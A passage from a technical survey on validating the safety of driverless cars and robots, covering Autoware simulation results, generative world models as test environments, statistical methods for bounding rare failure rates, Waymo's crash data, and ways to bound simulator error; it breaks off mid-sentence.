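*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The researchers first checked the simulator with only human-like drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with the real Michigan figure of 3.00. As at the roundabout, they had calibrated the simulator to real crash data, so the agreement is weak evidence that it would predict anything else correctly. They had no real data to check its traffic density,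 speeds and waiting times at signals.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It handled cut-ins and traffic lights without a collision, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. The test deliberately includes many difficult cases, so this figure does not estimate how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians in a city. Over about 3,500 laps of the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, compared with an average of one per 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan.

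The gap is about a thousandfold, so the conclusion does not depend on the details of the simulator. Even if the simulated traffic caused ten times too many crashes, Autoware would still be about 100 times worse than the average driver. The simulator would be much less useful for judging a car about as safe as a human driver, because a twofold error could reverse the result.

The laps also exposed faults that the researchers had not been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then remained stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which suggests that a system that passes one case may fail similar ones. Autoware's developers fixed the fault. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account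 for traffic lights.

The researchers then drove a real car running Autoware around the physical Mcity track and again observed crashes. The other vehicles were virtual and came from the same simulator, so this checked the simulation of the car more than the simulation of the traffic. In both settings, the software received the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of estimating them from sensor data. The crash rate therefore reflects Autoware's decisions but not any mistakes it would make in recognising what is on the road.

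### Generated video as a test environment

To include those mistakes, a simulator has to supply sensor data, as generative world models do. In these models, a neural network generates the next images from the images so far and the system's latest action. The system responds with another action, and the cycle repeats.

Waymo (2026) introduced such a model in February. It is adapted from Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos, and it generates laser distance measurements as well as camera images. Engineers can change the route in a recorded drive to see what would have happened, rearrange the other vehicles, or change the weather with a text prompt. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can generate such scenes even if Waymo's cars have never met them on the road, which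 is a great advantage over a model that learns only from the fleet's recordings.

Such scenarios can show that a car reacts badly to something, but they do not give an estimate of residual risk, because the engineers decide how often an elephant appears. Estimating that risk would require knowing how common each scenario is on real roads. Waymo's announcement contains no figures on how closely its cars' behaviour in generated drives matches their behaviour in real ones.

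Other companies have connected driving software to generated video in the same way. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a generative simulator with one that reconstructs recorded scenes, using the same driving software in both. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes 45-second videos from seven camera views at once, and closed-loop tests in which Xiaomi's driving software responds to generated images.

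*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gives one of the few numerical comparisons for driving, between a planner's outputs on real camera images and its outputs on the simulator's versions of them. The planner's chosen position four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0 per cent of frames. The simulated images were evidently good enough for this planner most of the time. This is not evidence that other vehicles would behave realistically in a fully generated drive, because the real images determined their positions in this test.

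### Comparing predictions with real robots

Researchers can check a world model more easily with robots that handle objects on a table, because they can set up the same scene and run a real trial. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind checked a world model this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements. They used it to evaluate eight versions of the software that controls a two-armed robot, on five tasks such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. People watched the generated videos and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

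The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting further tests in altered scenes. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. When the researchers altered the scenes, the model correctly predicted that a new object to handle would cause more trouble than a new background, and that extra objects lying around would cause the least. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

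A high correlation between predicted and real success rates is enough for choosing between robots but not for estimating risk. Suppose three robots fail in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of real trials, and a model predicts 40, 50 and 60 per cent. The correlation is perfect and the ranking correct, but the best robot's predicted failure rate is four times its real rate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) nevertheless treats this correlation as a key measure of a world model, and other studies also report it, including *PlayWorld* (2026), where it was 0.877.

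*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six robot control programs, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, the world model received only the first image and the full sequence of actions for each session. The programs did not choose their actions in response to the generated images, so an error in the images could not lead them into further errors, as it could in a closed loop.

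The Veo model underestimated success rates, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) overestimated them, so testers cannot apply one standard correction to every model. The best model in *DreamTrue* (2026) had an average error of 7.1 percentage points, down from 12.9 for the baseline. This improvement is useful for comparing robots, but the remaining error is about 700 times the failure threshold of $10^{-4}$ per item that He and colleagues cite for robots that handle objects. The error was also measured against a conventional simulator, which may itself be wrong about real robots.

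### Objects from nowhere and imaginary successes

In one of the Veo videos, a new object suddenly appeared while the robot's gripper was touching another object. Choromanski and colleagues found contact with small objects especially difficult to simulate, and their videos lasted only eight seconds. Such faults are common enough that *PiL-World* (2026) measures how much of a video passes before the first obvious fault, such as an object vanishing or two camera views contradicting each other. A grasp that succeeds in the video but would have failed in reality is more dangerous than an obvious fault, because nothing in the video looks wrong and people have no reason to discard it.

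Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that this happens often. They altered a robot arm's successful movements, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran the altered movements to see which failed. A model trained further only on successful demonstrations predicted an outcome closer to success for 90 per cent of the failures on a physical arm. Including such failures in the further training reduced this share to 33 per cent. In one set of simulated tasks, however, similar training also raised the share of successful movements that the model wrongly predicted would fail, from 31 to 38 per cent.

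A model can also predict the right number of failures but get their types wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models and sorted robot failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. On one group of simulated tasks, the models' predicted frequencies for these types were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. An engineer who relied on these predictions might work on the wrong part of the robot.

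The same study looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a robot's success rate, such as moving the basket it was supposed to put a cloth in. In 95.2 per cent of the comparisons on those tasks, the world models predicted too small a change in success. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because testers most need the model to be accurate where the system begins to fail.

The person or program that counts the failures can also make mistakes. In some examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), the language model GPT-4o gave high scores to videos in which almost nothing changed and the robot clearly did not complete its task.

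World models can still help engineers find real dangers. Choromanski and colleagues searched generated scenes for unsafe behaviour and found one in which a robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and another in which it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When they recreated both scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way. A test like this can be useful even if the model is inaccurate, because engineers can check each failure it finds, although they cannot check the failures it misses.

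### What nobody wrote down

A learned simulator depends on assumptions about data and generalisation, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*. A test result from such a simulator usually depends on at least the following:

- People in the place of operation behave like those in the recordings. Yan and colleagues used separate recordings for a roundabout in Germany, and a model of one American roundabout provides little reason for confidence about another country. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that driving models often perform much worse under distribution shift and calls for tests in new cities.
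- The recordings cover the weather, light and seasons in which the system will operate.
- The sensors recorded everything that matters. The roundabout network receives only positions and headings, so it cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one except through the way vehicles move.
- The recordings contain the kinds of behaviour that cause harm. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.
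- Where the recordings contain nothing similar, the model fills the gap correctly.

The last of these is the hardest to examine, because every model fills gaps in its own way. The roundabout simulator uses bell-shaped distributions and a rule that pushes vehicles apart, both described in the published method. A video generator uses patterns learned from a huge number of videos unrelated to testing cars. An engineer can ask it for a pickup being towed backwards at an angle and get a convincing picture, but the picture is no evidence that the pickup will swing out in a bend as a real one would. That depends on what the generator learned from those videos.

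## How many tests a claim about rare failures needs

Even if dangerous scenarios came up in a learned environment exactly as often as on the road, a tester would have to decide how many scenarios to run before claiming that failures are rare. The number depends mainly on how low a failure rate the tester wants to claim.

### Passing every test

A system that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ in each scenario has a chance of $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of passing $n$ independent scenarios, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. When a system passes all $n$, the tester can therefore say that its failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ with confidence

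$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ has to be 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

These are the numbers for the thresholds that He and colleagues cite for robots, driverless cars and aircraft:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (robots, per item) | about 30,000 |
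| 5 in 10 million (driverless cars, "per population") | about 6 million |
| 1 in a billion (aircraft, per flight hour) | about 3 billion |

Each test has to use the same unit as the failure threshold. For aircraft, that unit is an hour of flight, and 3 billion hours are about 340,000 years. A simulator running on 10,000 computers, each 100 times faster than real time, could simulate them in about four months. However, its model error would also have to be below one failure in a billion hours.

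The number of tests, like the standard error, does not depend on how complicated the environment is. The tester needs 6 million scenarios whether each has four variables or four million, although complicated scenarios may take longer to simulate. Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, whereas raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the number by only about half, to about $4.6/\varepsilon$.

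A confidence of 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate at or above the threshold would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the system is safe with a probability of 95 per cent. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a car that failed in exactly 5 of 10 million scenarios, about one of the cars would pass all 6 million tests. Even a car twice as safe as required would fail 1.5 times on average in 6 million tests, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing them all.

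By this rule, passing 36 random cut-ins would only rule out failure rates above 8 per cent. Most of the confidence in Liu and colleagues' 36-case cut-in test therefore comes from their assumption about similar cases. They count fewer cases as similar to a hard case than to an easy one, but in the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure among the similar cases to zero.

### When some tests fail

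A tester who sees failures can still bound the failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method, takes the number of failures $k$ in $n$ tests and finds the failure rate $p$ at which so few failures would be just barely believable:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures. Any failure rate above the solution would make that probability smaller than 5 per cent, so the tester rules it out. With $k=0$ the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. To show that failures are rarer than 5 in 10 million, a tester needs about 6 million tests if none fail, 9.5 million if one fails, and 34 million if ten fail.

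The longer test is less likely to reject a good system. If the plan allows ten failures in 34 million tests, a car twice as safe as required passes about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent under the shorter test.

The method assumes that the tests are independent, that the failure probability stays the same, and that the tester fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who keeps testing after each failure until the bound is good enough will approve bad systems more than 5 per cent of the time.

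The assumption of a constant failure probability fits software poorly, because engineers repair the faults they find. After a repair, the earlier tests apply only to the previous version of the program. He et al. accept that the proof has to start again after every update, since a single update can greatly change the system's behavior, and they know of no effective solution in use.

### Using near misses

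Counting failures doesn't record how close each test came to failure, since a car that stops 10 metres short of the one in front and one that stops 10 centimetres short both pass. Two other tools use a continuous measure of danger.

One method bounds the value at risk, a term from finance. Let $Y$ be a safety measure that is positive when the system fails, such as how many metres the car overshoots the point of contact. The value at risk $\text{VaR}_\varepsilon(Y)$ is the level that $Y$ exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The scenario approach, which also produced the braking limit from 1,000 recorded stops, uses the largest value of $Y$ in $N$ independent tests as an upper bound on this level. The bound holds with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

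Suppose that in 1,000 tests the car never came closer than 0.8 metres to the vehicle in front. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that it keeps at least 0.8 metres in 99.7 per cent of scenarios. This is more informative than "no crashes in 1,000 tests", but showing only that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ takes the same number of tests as before, because the formula is the same. Because the method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, it cannot provide information about events rarer than those in the sample.

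Extreme value theory does try to go beyond the sample. If the largest of many independent values from the same distribution, suitably rescaled, settles down to a fixed distribution as their number grows, that distribution must belong to one family:

$$G(x) = \exp\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the spread and $\xi$ how quickly the tail thins out. When He and colleagues apply this to the time between two road users occupying the same spot, they reverse the sign so that larger values are more dangerous. A positive value then represents a crash, which has probability $1-G(0)$.

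Suppose an engineer takes the closest encounter of each day at a junction and fits $\mu = -1.5$ seconds and $\sigma = 0.2$ seconds. The answer then depends heavily on $\xi$:

| Fitted $\xi$ | Probability of a crash per day |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 in 270 |
| 0 (as a limit) | about 1 in 1,800 |
| −0.1 | about 1 in a million |
| −0.2 | zero |

With a few hundred days of data, the engineer could easily misjudge $\xi$ by 0.1. In the last row, the probability of a crash is zero, because a tail with $\xi = -0.2$ ends half a second before contact.

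More days would reduce this error, but the theory's conditions may fail however much data there is. Encounters at a junction do not all come from one distribution, because rain, darkness and rush hour change it. A worse problem is that crashes may have different causes from near misses. Attentive drivers who squeeze through small gaps produce most of the close encounters, and they rarely let the gap shrink to nothing. A driver who has fallen asleep may cause a crash without ever appearing among the near misses, so a tail fitted to attentive drivers cannot be used to estimate the risk of that kind of crash.

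### Making dangerous scenarios more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by changing how often each scenario comes up, then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose the car ahead makes a very hard stop in 1 of 10,000 scenarios, and the system crashes in 1 of 100 of those and never otherwise, so the true failure rate is one in a million. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value, the tester needs about 100 crashes, and so about 100 million scenarios drawn at their usual frequencies.

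Now let the tester make hard stops happen in half of all scenarios. They are 5,000 times as common as they should be, so each crash after a hard stop gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. In 20,000 scenarios there are about 10,000 hard stops and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = 0.000001$$

This is the right answer, with the same standard error of about 10 per cent, from 5,000 times fewer tests.

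In traffic, the tester changes actions within a scenario instead of choosing whole scenarios. The weight is then a product over the time steps, with $P$ for the probability of the other vehicles' actions $u_k$ in the situation $s_k$ in normal traffic, and $q$ for their probability in the test:

$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

If the test changes how many vehicles behave at every step, this product varies widely between scenarios, and a few scenarios with very large weights largely determine the estimate. A good test therefore changes as little as possible. At each moment, the Driving Intelligence Test by Liu and colleagues changes the behaviour of only the vehicle most able to cause a crash. It scores each action a vehicle could take by multiplying the action's normal probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. If a neighbour brakes hard with probability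 0.001 and this would cause a crash one time in five, braking scores 0.0002. A lane change with probability 0.01 and a crash chance of one in 1,000 scores only 0.00001. The test then makes high-scoring actions more common, so the neighbour will mostly brake.

The method goes back to *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), in which Feng and colleagues reported that such sparse changes to normal traffic cut the necessary test miles by several orders of magnitude. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), they let neural networks learn when a vehicle should do something dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, works badly here because almost no moment of driving affects whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues therefore removed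 the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they called the method "dense". They reported tests between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling, so a claim that needs 6 million scenarios would need as few as 60.

Such factors depend on the system under test. They are largest when failures are very rare and nearly all of one recognisable kind, as in the hard-stop example.

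Splitting, which He and colleagues mention, is another way to reach rare failures faster, and it suits crashes that develop in stages. Suppose the gap falls below 10 metres in 1 of 100 scenarios, below 3 metres in 1 of 100 of those, and to zero in 1 of 100 of those. The crash rate is then one in a million, but the tester can estimate the probability of each stage with a few thousand runs by restarting from the end of the previous one. Splitting does not help with crashes that happen without any warning stage.

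### Failures that nobody looked for

Importance sampling requires the tester to know roughly where the failures are. The system in the example might also crash every time it meets a pickup being towed backwards, which happens in 1 of 500,000 scenarios. Its true failure rate would then be three in a million, and two thirds of the failures would have nothing to do with hard stops.

The tester does not know this and runs the same 20,000 scenarios. About 10,000 of them contain no hard stop, and the chance that at least one of these includes a towed pickup is 2 per cent. So 98 per cent of the time, the tester reports one failure in a million with a standard error of 10 per cent. That estimate is a third of the true rate, and nothing in the results reveals the error. The other 2 per cent of the time, a single crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 100 in a million, more than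 30 times the true rate.

The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but the result of a single run can be far off. The average is correct only if every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the test, because a failure that cannot appear is left out of the estimate.

Six million ordinary scenarios would have included about 12 towed pickups, even if no one had thought of them. Ordinary sampling is slow because nothing happens in most of the situations it covers, but an unsuspected weakness would show up in those same situations.

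Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. This works for dangers that driverless cars share with people. It works less well for errors a person would not make, such as when Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because another vehicle faced a red light. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of driverless cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, a test that concentrates on obviously dangerous moments may neglect much of the risk. They allow for errors in their model by mixing normal behaviour into the altered vehicle's actions.

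Testers can also use test results to correct their guess about where failures occur. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, shifts the sampling towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends this method to systems that make a sequence of decisions, and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. Adapting helps with failures near those already found, but it cannot direct the sampling towards a type of failure that never appears in any batch.

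### The classic limits

In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not justify the claims made for aircraft software, because showing a failure rate near one in a billion hours takes far more testing than anyone could do. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions' failure rates are multiplied. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that would take just as many tests.

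Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, they should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To be confident about a billion hours, they would need either a comparable amount of testing or other strong reasons, such as a proof.

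Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. They estimated that this would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Smith (2018) quoted that estimate to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*.

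It takes much longer to show that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 44, and with fewer miles the difference could easily be due to chance. The same paper criticises this and two other estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

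Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. That still holds, but they considered only test fleets. Companies have since put driverless cars into public service and accumulated the miles after release.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, except for the deaths, which use the national rate from Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

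| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | about 440 | about 80 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3 | no separate count |

Chance can no longer plausibly explain the differences in the first three outcomes. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo's count is only 3, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9, less than a sixth of the human figure. Differences in how people and companies report crashes matter more than sampling error. Waymo corrects the human injury count for crashes that nobody reported to the police, but not the other two counts, so its comparisons for those two probably understate its advantage slightly.

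Waymo chose the method and published the results, so an outside check is valuable. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure for injuries.

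Empty cars could explain part of the difference. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passengers, and an empty car has no occupant to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open in empty cars too, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though it does not rule out a smaller effect on injuries.

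Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumes that nobody died, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so only a count of zero would come close to being significant. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The national rate is also a rough standard for Waymo's fleet, because the company's comparison covers city streets but not freeways.

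With so few events, much depends on what counts as one. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August. Few people would blame the Waymo, because a car hit the man first, but a comparison that ignores fault may have to count his death. The June figures did not cover Dallas.

For further evidence on deaths, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids deadly mistakes that people make, but the sample contains no crash that only a driverless car would cause.

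Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 435 million miles in spring 2027. Roughly that distance may be enough to show a reduction in deaths if the fleet prevents nine in ten. If it prevents only one in five, driving the 5 billion miles needed would take more than 20 years.

The totals also combine places and kinds of crash for which there is little data. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with airbag deployments, compared with an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.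 IIHS could not calculate crash rates for any other company's fleet because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of Waymo's software. Pooling them is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the current version. Even at its mid-2026 pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version, and any update in that time would restart the count.

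## Measuring the error of a learned environment

Every software update restarts the count of real miles, so developers have to judge most new versions by simulated miles. A simulator can supply billions of miles, but the failure rate in simulation may differ from the rate on the road. Using the simulated rate to support a claim about the road requires an upper bound on that difference.

### Where the error comes from

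Let $R(\phi,\pi)$ be the residual risk of the system $\phi$ in the environment $\pi$. The tester wants this number, but runs a model of the system, $\hat\phi$, in a model of the environment, $\hat\pi$, and measures a failure rate $F$ in $n$ scenarios. He and colleagues connect the two by adding and subtracting the risks in between:

$$R(\phi,\pi) = F + \big[R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi) - F\big] + \big[R(\phi,\hat\pi) - R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)\big] + \big[R(\phi,\pi) - R(\phi,\hat\pi)\big]$$

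On the right, everything except $R(\phi,\pi)$ cancels. No bracket is larger than its absolute value, so

$$R(\phi,\pi) \le F + \text{sampling error} + \text{system error} + \text{environment error}$$

If the right-hand side is below the threshold $\theta$, so is the true risk. Their Theorem 1 states this for the scenarios that remain after others have been proved safe.

The system error is the change in risk when the real car replaces its model while the traffic stays simulated. The environment error is the further change when real traffic replaces the simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues came close to measuring the system error when they drove a real car around a test track among virtual vehicles, but the car received those vehicles' exact positions.

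Running more simulated tests reduces only the sampling error. The other two errors are differences between exact risks, so they don't depend on the number of tests.

The theorem does not give a way to calculate these errors. The environment error contains $R(\phi,\pi)$, the number the tester is trying to find, and He and colleagues describe bounding it as an open problem. A tester who reports only a simulated failure rate and a confidence interval is in effect assuming that both model errors are zero. The bound can also be too pessimistic, because errors can cancel. For example, a simulator with overly polite drivers and a car model with overly weak brakes might together give the right risk.

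### A simulator that is wrong about one situation

Suppose a car fails only when an object falls off the vehicle ahead, and it fails in a fifth of those cases, both in the simulator and on the road. Objects fall in 1 of 100,000 real scenarios but in only 1 of a million simulated ones.

The simulated risk is $0.000001 \times 0.2$, or 0.2 in a million, below the threshold of 0.5 in a million that He and colleagues cite for driverless cars. The true risk is 2 in a million, four times the threshold. The system error is zero, and the environment error is 1.8 in a million.

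Running more simulated tests makes the estimate of simulated risk more precise, but does not correct the error caused by differences between the learned environment and the real one. With 20 failures in 100 million scenarios, the 95 per cent upper bound on the simulated risk is 2.9 in 10 million. With 2,000 failures in 10 billion scenarios, it falls to about 2.1 in 10 million.

The usual checks of realism would probably miss the mistake. The extra falling objects account for 9 real scenarios in a million, too few to visibly change the distribution of speeds or gaps. Recreating individual scenarios in the simulator and comparing the results would not help either, because the simulator is wrong only about how often objects fall, and the car handles each falling object equally well in simulation and in reality.

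### Density ratios

He and colleagues suggest treating the environment error as a problem of density ratio estimation. The density ratio of a scenario is how much more likely it is in the real environment than in the simulated one:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x;\phi,\pi)}{p(x;\phi,\hat\pi)}, \qquad R(\phi,\pi) = E_{P(x;\phi,\hat\pi)}\big[w(x)\,f(x)\big]$$

The weights work as in importance sampling, except that the tester doesn't know the probability in the numerator and must estimate the ratio from recordings.

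One standard way to estimate the ratio of real to simulated density is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated scenarios. If the classifier correctly gives a scenario a probability $c$ of being real, the ratio is $c/(1-c)$. For a falling object, $c$ should be 10/11, which gives a ratio of 10 and corrects the simulated risk from 2 in 10 million to 2 in a million.

This $c$ is hard to learn. A million real and a million simulated scenarios would contain about ten real falling objects and one simulated one, and a neural network could easily ignore 11 examples in two million. If the simulator happened to produce two falling objects instead of one, the estimated ratio would be 5 instead of 10. If the simulator can never produce a falling object, reweighting its scenarios cannot recover the missing risk.

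He and colleagues also suggest using expert knowledge to decide which rare situations to model more accurately first. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with their criticism that different experts can reach different results with quantitative risk assessment, an older method that estimates the probability of each chain of events leading to an accident. Until there are enough real data, any limit on the environment error will depend on expert judgement too.

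### Assuming a limit on the gap

The simplest approach is to assume that the simulator is accurate or that its error is at most a stated amount. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats a simulator as a random number generator that produces one score per run. Its bounds on the failure rate and average performance apply to any simulator, including a learned world model, but assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator matches reality exactly.

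Confidence bounds on the error need a correction when a developer tests several versions of a learned environment and picks the best. If each of 20 versions has its own 95 per cent bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be up to 64 per cent if the tests are independent, and the version that looks best may rank first because its bound is wrong.

Vincent and colleagues relax the assumption of an exact match by calculating how much a given mismatch lowers confidence and how to restore it. For a failure rate, the simplest version is to assume that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $g$ and add $g$ to the simulated bound. In the falling-object example, a $g$ of 1 in 10 million raises the bound from 2.9 to 3.9 in 10 million, which is still below the threshold, so the tester wrongly approves the car. A $g$ of 2 in a million would cover the true gap, but it is larger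 than the threshold, so the tester could not approve any car, even one that never failed in the simulator.

A limit on the density ratio is more useful for rare events. Suppose the tester assumes that no dangerous scenario is more than ten times as common on the road as in the simulator, and that the model of the car is accurate. The true risk is then at most ten times the simulated risk, or 2.9 in a million in the example, and the tester rightly refuses approval. A better car could pass if its simulated risk were below 5 in 100 million, but showing this would take about 60 million simulated scenarios without a failure. Stating the limit makes an implicit assumption explicit, so other people can try to refute it, for instance by counting falling objects on real roads.

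Simulators can also suggest where they are likely to be wrong. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train robots in simulation to keep the expected cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit in reality. In simplified form, their bound is

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost, with later costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. $D$ is the average distance between the simulator's predictions of the next state and what really happens, and $L$ measures how strongly future costs depend on the current state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so even a small error at each step can make the bound very loose.

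Calculating $D$ requires real data, so As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement between many simulators with different physical settings. They penalise the robot for entering states where the simulators disagree. With this method, two physical robots kept to their safety limits on first use. In one illustration with a four-legged robot, disagreement rose when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

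The substitution assumes that reality is close to the simulated versions, so it fails if all the simulators leave out the same thing. If none of them simulates loads falling off vehicles, their predictions about the lorry ahead will agree and the penalty there will be small.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace a single limit on the gap with a function of the system's state $x$ and its command $u$. They compare simple equations of motion, $f$, with a detailed simulator, $\hat f$, that includes random noise $w$. For each state variable $i$, they look for a function $\gamma_i$ such that

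$$\big|E_w[\hat f_i(x,u,w)] - f_i(x,u)\big| \le \gamma_i(x,u)$$

They run the simulator many times from each state on a grid, with every possible command. Between grid points, they rely on limits on how quickly the equations and the simulator's average result can change. They also need a limit on how much the noise makes the results vary. A controller that allows for errors up to $\gamma_i$ should then work both in the equations and in the simulator.

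In 1,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot from the same starting point, a controller designed without regard to the noise caused 44 collisions, and the new controller caused none. Sangeerth and colleagues report a guarantee of 95.95 per cent, which is their confidence in a statement about the robot's average path and does not measure how often a single run strays into an obstacle. This robot has three state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with their number.

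For road safety, the main limitation is that the measured gap is between two models. Sangeerth and colleagues assume the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Real trials can replace these assumptions. In SureSim, the method of Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a team tests a robot in a small number of real set-ups and recreates each one in a simulator. The team also runs many more set-ups in the simulator alone. If $Y_i$ is the real result in set-up $i$ and $S_i$ the simulated result, the basic estimate is

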